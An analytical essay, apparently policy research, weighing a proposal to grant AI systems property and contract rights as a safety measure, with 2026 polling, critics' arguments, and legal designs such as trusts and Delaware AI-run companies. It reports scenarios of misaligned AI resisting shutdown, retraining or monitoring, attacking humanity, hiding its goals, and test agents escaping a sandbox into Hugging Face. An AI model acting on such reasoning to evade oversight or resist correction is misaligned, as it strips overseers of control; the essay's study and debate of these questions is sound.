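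Guive Assadi also supports AI property rights, and wants AI systems to be able to earn wages, own shares and land, and refuse work. He told Filan (2026), in *48*, that his proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's because theirs relies on AI still wanting to employ humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

### Which systems should have rights, and when?

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, so rights would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A high-power system could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and would need nothing from it, so rights would not restrain it. Only systems in between have both the ability to attack and a reason to bargain.

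Their example of the cost of war shows why the middle group might be large. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40%:

0.5 × 80% = 40%

Any peaceful division that gave both sides more than 40% would be better for both than fighting. But peace could still be harsh for humans. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. A deal that left humans with just 10% would then be better than war for both sides.

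Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it earn money to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI might use peaceful trade to become highly powerful and then attack with no risk of defeat. They still think rights would lower the danger overall, because they expect an early war if AIs have no rights. Someone who thinks an early war is unlikely has less reason to accept the risk of granting rights.

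To reduce it, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from improving its own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require the AI to report how it used its computing power and to give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so regulators could fine it in proportion to the offence.

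People could also increase what an AI would lose by attacking. An off-switch that worked only some of the time might be enough to deter an AI that had a good income from trade. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Losing those chips might hurt AI much more than people.

They want legislatures to grant rights before the first moderately powerful system arrives. Since nobody is likely to know exactly when that will be, they would rather act too early than too late. Granting rights would make sense, at the earliest, once AI systems can use them to their own benefit. The law treats children somewhat like this, by letting them cancel most contracts they sign.

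One objection to AI rights is that society might find it hard to take them back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite against AI rights if an AI attempted a takeover. This reply is hard to reconcile with their criticism of a right not to be shut down, which they think AI would distrust because humans could repeal it. Rights that people would withdraw only after an attack might still encourage good behaviour. But an AI that had kept every contract could lose its property because of what another AI had done, and knowing this would make it trust the law less.

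### Putting the rights into practice

Filan asked whether reputation could keep people and AI systems from cheating each other without any change in the law, since cheaters would find fewer partners. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Reputation also would not stop an owner from taking everything its AI had earned, because the owner already legally owns those earnings.

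A system with these rights could refuse to work for the company that built it. Salib agreed that a simple version of the law would make it very hard to profit from such systems, so companies might stop building them or move abroad. He suggested that an AI could owe its developer perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors received a fixed return. An AI might accept this in exchange for being created, although the payments would make some deals with humans unprofitable.

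The proposal also conflicts with some current safety methods, such as monitoring AI systems and retraining those that behave badly. In Salib's view, monitoring that forces a misaligned AI to do only what its owner wants counts as an attack in the model and gives the AI a reason to evade it. He would still allow monitoring to detect theft or other crimes. Safety tests before release are a harder problem, because a system that must be shut down or retrained if it fails has the same reason to resist as it does today. Salib had no complete answer to this.

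Courts would also need to know who owned what, but a single AI model can run as thousands of copies, each holding a different conversation. Filan wondered whether the legal person would be the model, one copy or even one conversation. Salib thought lawmakers should choose whichever made contracts easiest to enforce, and compared the choice to older laws that gave property to a household rather than to each of its members. But he called the question unclear and said it needed technical research.

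Finally, people may be unable to check what they have bought from an AI. Filan gave the example of an AI that sells a vaccine which works at first but kills its users five years later. Salib answered that the time limit for a lawsuit often starts only when the victim discovers the harm, or reasonably could have. That would help if a defective product injured a few people, but not if the AI was using the vaccine to attack humanity, because, as he and Goldstein argue, a court cannot enforce a contract after humanity has lost.

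Salib told Filan that the proposal was not "one weird trick that solves AI risk". He called the model very simple and hoped that game theorists would test more realistic versions. The model shows how rights could remove one motive for violence, but it does not yet estimate how much they would improve safety.

### The claim about political appeal

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein recommend the safety argument even to people who care mainly about AI suffering. They say it avoids unsolved problems in ethics and neuroscience and is "politically more palatable". They also say it would protect AI welfare more reliably, because an AI may know better than people what is good for it and could use money and contracts to pursue it.

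Salib and Goldstein defend the political claim in only a few paragraphs of their article. They call rights based on welfare "a costly gift from humans to AIs" because people would lose some of their freedom to use or delete the systems. They argue that humans seldom make such gifts, with factory farming as their main example. The three studies they cite on consumers' willingness to pay concern farm-animal welfare, laying hens and ethical products. They add that the reluctance to help outsiders may have deep evolutionary roots.

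Rights based on safety, by contrast, would give people a way out of a destructive conflict in return. Salib and Goldstein cite human trade and cleaner fish as evidence that mutually beneficial arrangements can last. Cleaner fish safely enter the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth.

Salib and Goldstein cite no poll, experiment or legislative vote on AI rights. Their evidence gives good reason to expect resistance to burdensome rights justified by sympathy for AI, but it does not show that voters would support rights justified by safety. A voter who believes that AI might attack humanity could reject both and prefer to forbid companies to build it. Salib and Goldstein say such a ban "might be wise, if feasible", but they turn to rights because they doubt that governments could agree on a ban and enforce it.

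Salib does not expect the article to win over the public directly. He told Filan that at some point everyone may decide that something must be done about AI, and officials will then look for ready-made ideas. They might ban capable systems, order companies to control them strictly, or choose what he calls "small-l liberalism for AIs". He cites as precedent Lina Khan's student article on the dangers of large companies, which he believes led to her appointment as head of the Federal Trade Commission and a change in American competition policy. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* introduces a later paper in which he and Goldstein argue more broadly that free markets and democracy may already hold most of the answers for governing the far future.

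Legal scholars have taken the proposal more seriously than Salib expected. When he presented it at Fordham Law School, the faculty went straight to questions such as whether the payoffs were right. But law professors do not have to win elections, so their interest is weak evidence of how a bill would fare.

The advice on timing makes the political claim harder to defend. Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights while AI is still weak, partly because people could still make the systems work for nothing, and giving that up would prove their sincerity. They add in a footnote that trade might be worth more to people than forced work even then. If it were not, voters would have to give up an immediate benefit for protection from a future danger, which is close to the kind of altruistic sacrifice that Salib and Goldstein think people rarely make.

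## Would the safety argument win more support than the moral one?

Salib and Goldstein claim that the safety argument is "politically more palatable" than an appeal to AI welfare. This has some support, but polls and message tests from 2026 mostly count against it. Most Americans are worried about AI and favour measures that would slow it down or put it under tighter human control. Few want AI systems to hold legal rights.

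The safety argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, so it could win over some sceptics. But it supports the rights to own property and make contracts, which are less popular with the public than a ban on cruelty. Several well-known safety campaigners also treat the danger from AI as a reason to refuse it rights.

### Rights without a verdict on consciousness

A sponsor who relies on the moral-status argument has to persuade colleagues that an AI system is, or might be, conscious. In late 2024, only 17% of the main AIMS sample thought that sentient AI existed. A legislator who is certain that machines feel nothing could still vote for a bill based on the safety argument.

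*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a similar approach to personhood in general. It describes personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for many reasons, especially to solve practical problems. A society could grant parts of the bundle separately, without first discovering whether an AI "really" is a person. Alexander and Simon likewise observe that many reasons for considering AI rights concern human safety, legal coherence and governance, and do not depend on the welfare of the systems.

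The idea of a person without a soul is also old in Church law. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose AI personhood, mention a 1250 commentary in which Pope Innocent IV treated monasteries as fictional persons. A monastery could hold certain rights, but because it had no soul, those rights differed in kind from a human's. A Christian legislator could in principle put an AI system in the same category without saying anything about its dignity. Pope Leo XIV's other objection, that AI rights would obscure human responsibility, would still apply.

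Earlier research also gives a sponsor some encouragement. Dreksler and colleagues found that strong majorities favored holding a conscious AI accountable, so a sponsor could start with the AI's duty to pay for damage and then explain that it cannot pay unless it owns something. In Lima and colleagues' experiment, a practical comparison with companies and a river worked better than reminding people of past injustice, though none of the cards mentioned danger from AI.

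### Concern about AI in the polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Seventy-three percent were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In a Politico poll published that month, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would lead to human extinction, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. That includes 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who thought extinction almost certain. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

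The 17% figure is probably better evidence of alarm about AI than of how many Americans really expect it to wipe out humanity. People who expected that would presumably vote on little else, yet Transformer concluded that AI did not seem to decide many races in the November midterms.

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

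*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Each poll worded its question differently, and between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in the polls that reported results by party. The September and October polls followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and concern may fall if the incidents stop.

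### Control or bargains?

Voters who fear AI may want to control AI systems rather than make deals with them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, was favoured by 86% and opposed by 9%. Some 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down.

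AI rights would have to compete with these measures, which are much easier to explain. A voter can support safety standards without having an opinion on whether a future machine would honor a contract.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The safety argument for rights is about systems that act on their own, so it does not address the larger group's main worry. It might even add to that worry, because a criminal or a company could hide behind an AI that owned property. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a bill's sponsor would gain little from their endorsement.

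Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for The Center Square, a news service, from 1 to 4 June 2026. According to its article *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds*, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool that humans control. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that only 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

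That 11% is much lower than the 31% who supported legal rights in the 2026 AIMS survey. AIMS respondents consider sentient AI and can favour both rights and subservience, whereas the June poll presented human control and legal rights as alternatives, as opponents of a real bill would. The June poll gave no reason for granting rights, so it cannot show how many of the 77% would change their minds after hearing the safety argument.

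### Which safety messages worked

The research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. It used dial tests, in which people in a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

The first script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident from July, in which OpenAI's test agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified,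 and risks that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

The most successful script began with familiar problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then told the Hugging Face story, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with six policies:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
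- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A sponsor of AI rights could not rely on support from people who don't fear one. People can want incident reports because they distrust AI companies, but the safety case for rights makes sense only to someone who thinks an AI might attack people and that attempts to control it might fail. The Hugging Face story could persuade voters that an AI might attack, but it gives them no particular reason to believe that property rights would have prevented the attack.

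Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. A law that relied on courts to enforce contracts with machines would probably attract similar doubts. Participants also disbelieved an opposing script that promised miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to gain vaccines and medical research by trading with AI, and a campaign that emphasised those benefits could sound much like that script.

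*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a survey of just over 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research and concludes that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Many of them might see peaceful trade with rich, independent machines as another such vision.

Engagious did not test AI rights, and its summary gives no number of participants. Focus groups can show why a message fails, but not what share of voters would support a policy. The kill switch is the clearest sign of trouble for the safety argument, because Salib and Goldstein count shutting down a misaligned AI as an attack. A sponsor could still include an emergency off-switch in the bill, but would have to explain when officials could use it.

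### *The Rights Monster*

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, start from the same fear of powerful AI as Salib and Goldstein but reach the opposite conclusion. In a working paper dated November 2026, they argue that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

They first consider whether an AI could deserve rights as humans do. They think it would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and has good and bad experiences, because human rights belong to an individual who goes on having experiences. In their view, the design of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and even if today's leading systems were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for having such rights. The problem gets worse as these systems come to work more like swarms than individuals.

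None of this affects the safety argument. Hoel and Aguirre's second argument is against the kind of personhood that companies have. They argue that almost any right would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, expects this slide because people find it easier to see a human being in an AI than in a company, and because AI systems can argue loudly for their own rights. Some would use whatever rights they had to obtain more. Hoel adds that rights inherently mean a loss of control, since their purpose is freedom from control.

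Hoel worries most that AI systems will gain rights through company law. Delaware is exploring a new type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. Companies have accumulated many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections, and an AI in charge of one could use them all. Hoel thinks this could begin in 2027.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that companies cannot use them to avoid liability. They want developers to build "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing them rights would be morally consistent. Building such networks would weaken the moral-status argument but not the safety argument, because a system that feels nothing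 can still pursue goals its owner does not want.

Others at the Future of Life Institute agree about personhood. Brakel reports that its founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, has called robot rights "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". The institute also led a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes both granting AI systems personhood and designing them so that they deserve it, according to the forum post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*. An AI rights bill would therefore face some of its firmest opposition from safety organisations.

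### How Salib and Goldstein could reply

Salib and Goldstein could answer that Hoel and Aguirre compare rights with a degree of control that people may not have. If a system can resist its owner, withholding rights does not restore the owner's control, and it leaves the system with nothing to lose. Alexander and Simon similarly argue that most security professionals would rather detain a cooperative suspect than defuse a minefield, even though the detention involves more paperwork.

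They could also point out that their package is narrow and bans investing in political influence. American law already treats foreign nationals similarly, since they can own property and sign contracts in the United States but may not spend money on its elections.

Delaware's plan could help Salib and Goldstein's case. If an AI can own property and make contracts by running a company, without any of the duties they would impose, a law written for AI might be safer. But a legislature could deal with the problem more simply by requiring a human to control every company, as Hoel and Aguirre would prefer.

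Their reply is weakest on whether the package of rights would stay narrow, since the rights of American corporations did not. Alexander and Simon, who think AI rights could improve safety, doubt that commercial rights would be enough. In a companion paper, they argue that in conflicts over an AI's survival, perhaps only rights that the state cannot suspend would reliably make cooperation the best choice for both sides. If they are right, the safety argument itself supports moving from rights like a company's towards rights like a human's, which is the expansion that Hoel and Aguirre fear. That expansion is not inevitable, since the Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017 without gaining political rights, although a river cannot campaign for them.

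Brakel, who also works at the Future of Life Institute, points out that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI would punish it as a fine punishes a person. Salib and Goldstein need only assume that the AI wants money or computing power to pursue its goals, which is likely for a system that plans. But they still have to assume that it values future trade enough, and voters have no experience to help them judge whether it does.

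An AI's request for rights could also make voters more suspicious. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that misaligned systems will seek autonomy by escaping or by persuading humans to grant them legal rights. Supporters of the safety argument would see such a request as a chance to bargain, but opponents would call it the first stage of a takeover, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

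### The November dispute over human control

In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The dispute showed how politically risky it had become to seem willing to give up control, although it was not about legal rights.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as saying in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that he had often advocated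 human control.

Rivals had already taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything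 different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

In a Harvard lecture in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that the displacement of humans is inevitable, which is not the same as thinking it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on 18 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, rejected a handover of control and also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

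By the end of the month, Altman, Wang and Amodei had all publicly opposed handing society over to AI. They may sincerely believe it, but they also had a reason to say so, since Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing decisions to AI would feed a political backlash. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

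Private-law rights fit neither side of Amodei's distinction. An AI that owned property would not govern anyone, but it would be working for itself, not just finishing a task for a human. Salib and Goldstein could argue that people also keep control of their future by making enforceable bargains with powerful strangers. That argument is harder to state briefly than Moore's objection.

### Accountability as a reason to refuse rights

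Opponents of AI rights already use accountability as an argument. Ohio's House Bill 469, for example, would deny AI systems the property rights that Salib and Goldstein want them to have. Both sides can say they want someone to pay the victim, but Ohio's bill is simpler and fits present law.

Brakel compares an AI person to a subsidiary that a company sets up to take risks and then lets fail. Recent lawsuits make it easy to understand why people might suspect companies of using AI rights to protect themselves. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes OpenAI's response to a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. The company invoked the First Amendment, said that it offered ChatGPT "as is", and argued that the boy had got around its safeguards. OpenAI was defending itself and did not claim rights for ChatGPT, but voters who have read about such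 cases may assume that any new right for a chatbot would really belong to its maker.

A sponsor could meet this objection by keeping the developer liable for anything the AI could not pay. Suppose an AI with $100,000 of its own causes $500,000 of damage. The victim would collect $100,000 from the AI and $400,000 from the developer, and would be no worse off than if the developer had to pay everything. But the developer would also lose money that the AI had earned, so the sponsor would gain the trust of consumer advocates but risk opposition from industry.

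### What the claim gets right and wrong

Salib and Goldstein may well be right if they mean that a bill on AI contract and property rights would win more support with a safety rationale than with a moral one. Few people think a machine's suffering is a reason to let it own property or make contracts, but sceptics could at least consider a practical reason.

If they mean that the rights they favour would be more popular than the rights a moral case supports, they are probably wrong about today's public. On Lima and colleagues' scale from −2 to +2, participants initially rated the right to hold assets at −0.98 and freedom from cruel treatment at 0.17. The most persuasive cards raised support for holding assets by 0.55 points:

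−0.98 + 0.55 = −0.43

Even after the cards on companies and rivers raised support for property rights, that support was still well below the starting level for protection from cruelty. A safety message would have to work considerably better than those cards just to close the gap. The ratings predate ChatGPT, but the June 2026 poll gives no sign that support for AI rights has grown since.

Timing makes the task harder. Salib and Goldstein want legislatures to act before anyone builds an AI that could fight humanity, but the Engagious tests suggest that many people find the danger plausible only after a real incident. After a serious attack, voters would believe in the danger, but they would also be angry, and a politician who proposed letting AI systems own property would seem to be rewarding them for the attack.

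Officials and legal scholars may be more receptive to the safety argument, since they have more time to consider the game theory, and Salib hopes mainly to influence them. Politicians may also find commercial arguments more persuasive than safety or moral ones. In June 2026, as Brakel recounts, President Javier Milei of Argentina outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, though he conceded that letting AI exercise independent judgement carries real risks. Delaware's plan also concerns companies. Corporations obtained their rights partly because it was convenient, and AI systems could obtain rights for the same reason without the public accepting that those rights improve safety.

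### An experiment to compare the arguments

The AIMS surveys and Lima and colleagues' experiment did not compare the moral and safety arguments, and Salib and Goldstein cite no study that does. Researchers could compare them by showing everyone the same bill and changing only the reason given for it.

The bill might let registered AI systems sign contracts, own a limited amount of property, and sue and be sued. It would bar them from voting and political spending, keep developers liable for unpaid damages, and allow officials to suspend a system in an emergency. After participants rated the bill once, researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups.

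| Group | Reason given for the bill | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | An AI may be able to suffer and should be able to protect itself | Machines feel nothing, and human needs come first |
| Safety | An AI with something to lose has less reason to attack people | Money and legal rights would help a dangerous AI escape control |
| Liability | An AI with its own funds could pay the people it harms | Companies would blame their AI and leave victims with less |
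| Comparison | None, only a neutral text of the same length | None, only a second neutral text |

Participants would rate the bill again after reading the reason for it, after reading the counter-argument, and two weeks later. The comparison group would fill a gap in Lima and colleagues' design. The researchers should test all the texts beforehand to make sure they are equally clear and well written.

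The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose about 30% of people support the bill and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. A standard rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group:

16 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.05² = 1,344

Four groups would need about 5,400 people, preferably matched to the census and not recruited only from Prolific. The study could use fewer people if the analysis accounted for each person's first rating. But some people might repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so part of the sample should skip the first rating.

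Giving every group the same bill on property and contracts favours the safety argument, because the moral-status argument fits welfare protections better. The researchers could give half of each group a bill against needlessly deleting AI systems or treating them cruelly. That would double the sample needed, but it would show separately whether safety is the better reason for a given law and whether it leads to a more popular law.

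Agreement alone would be weak evidence of how a real vote would go, so the survey should also count people with no opinion and ask respondents whether they would vote against a legislator who backed the bill. It should also ask every group about mandatory off-switches and a ban on building such systems. If a text about AI attacking humanity raised support for the rights bill by three points and support for a ban by fifteen, a legislator who saw both results would sponsor the ban.

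## Which limited measures could a legislature pass?

The easiest way for a legislature to make a promise to an AI system binding is through a trust that a human enforces. Such a trust gives the AI no rights of its own, and existing law allows most of the arrangement. Letting an AI sue on a contract would be much harder to pass. Delaware is considering whether to allow companies run by AI agents, and the idea has influential backers, but under the current draft only a company's owner could take the company's claims to court.

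### A promise of $100,000

Suppose a developer suspects that one of its AI systems is misaligned. It promises that if the system discloses its true goals, the developer will spend $100,000 on a purpose the system names. The developer would get a warning it might not otherwise get, and the AI would get something it wants without having to deceive anyone.

Researchers have already kept smaller promises like this. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) quotes a researcher who divided $4,000 according to a Claude model's requests, including $2,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $1,500 for an animal-charity fund. *Making deals with AIs* describes a trial in which the organisers split a bounty between six reports of minor misalignment from two Gemini models. One model's request was for donations to alignment research. The other's was for computing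 power to test it for bias, and the organisers ran the tests.

Nothing forced these researchers to pay. Goodwill may be enough for a $4,000 payment, but it is less reliable for a large sum due after the managers who promised it have left.

A statute cannot settle whether the AI told the truth. A system might confess to a minor fault, collect the money and hide its real aims, so any version of the promise needs an independent assessor. The developer could also make payment depend on something easier to check, such as the AI revealing a hidden flaw that engineers can reproduce. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends focusing on deals that people can verifiably complete soon, because these don't depend on anyone's long-term credibility.

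### The AI as a party to the contract

A legislature could let a registered AI system accept such an offer and enforce it in court. The AI would not have to own any money, because the statute could limit the remedy to ordering the developer to pay for the chosen purpose. The AI would sue in its own name through a lawyer, so the statute would also have to specify who pays the lawyer and which copy of the AI instructs the lawyer.

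That last point is difficult because AI systems can copy, split and merge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that the law therefore has to separate them into stable units before it can reward or punish any of them. If the developer retrained the system a month after the disclosure, a court would have to decide whether the new version still held the claim. Registering a saved copy of the weights would be one answer.

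*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that placing legal obligations on an AI would not by itself give it a reason to care about breaking them. This matters less here, because the AI has no obligation to disclose and is paid only if it does.

Under existing law, the developer can make the contract only with people or companies. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a version in which the humans who sign would publicly recommend that AI systems cooperate, and the developer would owe the signers the compensation if the agreed conditions were met. The recommendation matters because American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise made for nothing in return.

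Idaho and Utah would have to amend their exclusion laws before an AI could sue. Tennessee only excludes AI from the definition of "person", so a new statute there could work if it expressly named AI systems. The bill before the Ohio General Assembly would assign property associated with an AI to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. A claim to $100,000 is a kind of property, so in this example the claim would belong to the developer, which would owe the money to itself.

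Few voters would welcome this statute, which would let an AI system sue its maker. The right to enter contracts was among those that participants in Lima and colleagues' experiment liked least. Participants liked it more when it was worded indirectly, but a sponsor could not hide the bill's effect from voters for long.

### A trust with a human enforcer

In a trust, a person or institution, called the trustee, holds property for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2000. A trust normally needs a definite beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. The code makes exceptions for charitable trusts and for trusts that provide for the care of animals (section 408) or serve other lawful purposes (section 409).

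The pet-trust rule shows how the law can protect the interests of something it does not treat as a person. If an owner leaves money for a dog's care and the trustee spends it on something else, a person appointed as enforcer by the owner or a court can sue. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint an enforcer or remove a bad one. Section 409 also provides for an enforcer, but trusts under that section cannot be enforced for more than 21 years, a limit some states have changed.

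The developer would transfer $100,000 to a trustee, such as a bank, before asking the AI anything. The trust document would name the assessor, the enforcer and a deadline. If the assessor found the disclosure genuine, the trustee would spend the money on the AI's chosen purpose. Otherwise, the trustee would return it to the developer. The document would also have to state that the trust is irrevocable, because the code otherwise lets the developer cancel it.

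If the AI chose safety research or animal welfare, the trust would probably be charitable. The state attorney general or the developer could then enforce it. If the AI asked for someone to preserve its weights and run it for an hour a day, the trust would probably have to rely on section 409. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* similarly proposes earmarking a donation for a foundation whose job is to further the AI's interests.

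A short statute could fix the remaining weaknesses. It could confirm that an AI's request is a valid way to choose the trust's purpose, and let outsiders ask a court to replace a lax enforcer, as they can for pet trusts. It should also prevent judges from reducing the sum held in trust. Under sections 408 and 409, a judge who thinks a trust holds more than its purpose requires can return the excess to its creator, here the developer. In 2008 a New York judge used a similar power to cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's $12 million trust for her dog to $2 million.

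The AI would also need some reason to believe that the trust existed. Developers often test AI systems with invented scenarios, and a trust document would be easy to forge. A public register would help, but only if the AI could consult it without the developer interfering.

The enacted exclusion laws would probably not block a trust, because the trustee and the enforcer would hold all the legal rights. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals as well as AI, yet both allow pet trusts. Ohio's bill is riskier, since a court might treat the trust fund as property "associated with" the AI and assign it to the developer. Adding a sentence to the bill that exempts trusts would remove that risk.

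This design also suits public opinion better. It regulates what people do with money, leaves the developer liable for any harm, and fits the view that AI is a tool. Some people would still object to rewarding a misaligned system, and Suleyman might say that doing so teaches AI to feel entitled. But legislatures often amend trust law on the advice of lawyers' committees, with little public attention.

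### A company run by an AI agent

A legislature could let an AI manage a company, which can already own property and sue. It is unsettled whether existing law allows this. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be natural persons. The rules for limited liability companies are looser, and *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company alone. Some states also recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* (2026) would add Rhode Island to them.

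The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new kind of entity managed by an AI agent. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would have a single owner, who would have to provide enough capital for the business. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's chief justice, would decide which applicants to admit to a supervised trial. Each trial could last 24 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment.

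The AI would have less power than the publicity suggests. Section 81-702 of the draft provides that "only the member may initiate and maintain an action" to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction". The member could also change the AI's training, or dissolve the AIC at any time and keep whatever remained after its debts were paid.

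If the developer promised $100,000 to an AIC and was also its member, it would have to sue itself for breaking the promise. The member would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but nobody else could sue in the AIC's name to enforce them. An independent non-profit could be the member instead. A human-run organisation would then enforce the promise, much as in a trust, but this arrangement would also require paying a $1,000 annual tax and satisfying a committee.

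Like Delaware's AIC, the "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose would have human owners and AI managers, but it deals more directly with the problem of copies. Every act of the company would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other systems. The company would hold the claim to the $100,000, so a court would not have to decide which copy of the AI deserved it.

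### Delaware's backers and critics

Delaware has a financial reason to try this. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, has said a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues. When the investor Mark Cuban called in April for a state to let people form companies with AI agents, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" The main drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework.

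The backers argue that software already makes deals, and that a legal entity gives injured people someone to sue. Under the draft, a court would presume that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so it could apply rules about intent without deciding whether the AI had a mind.

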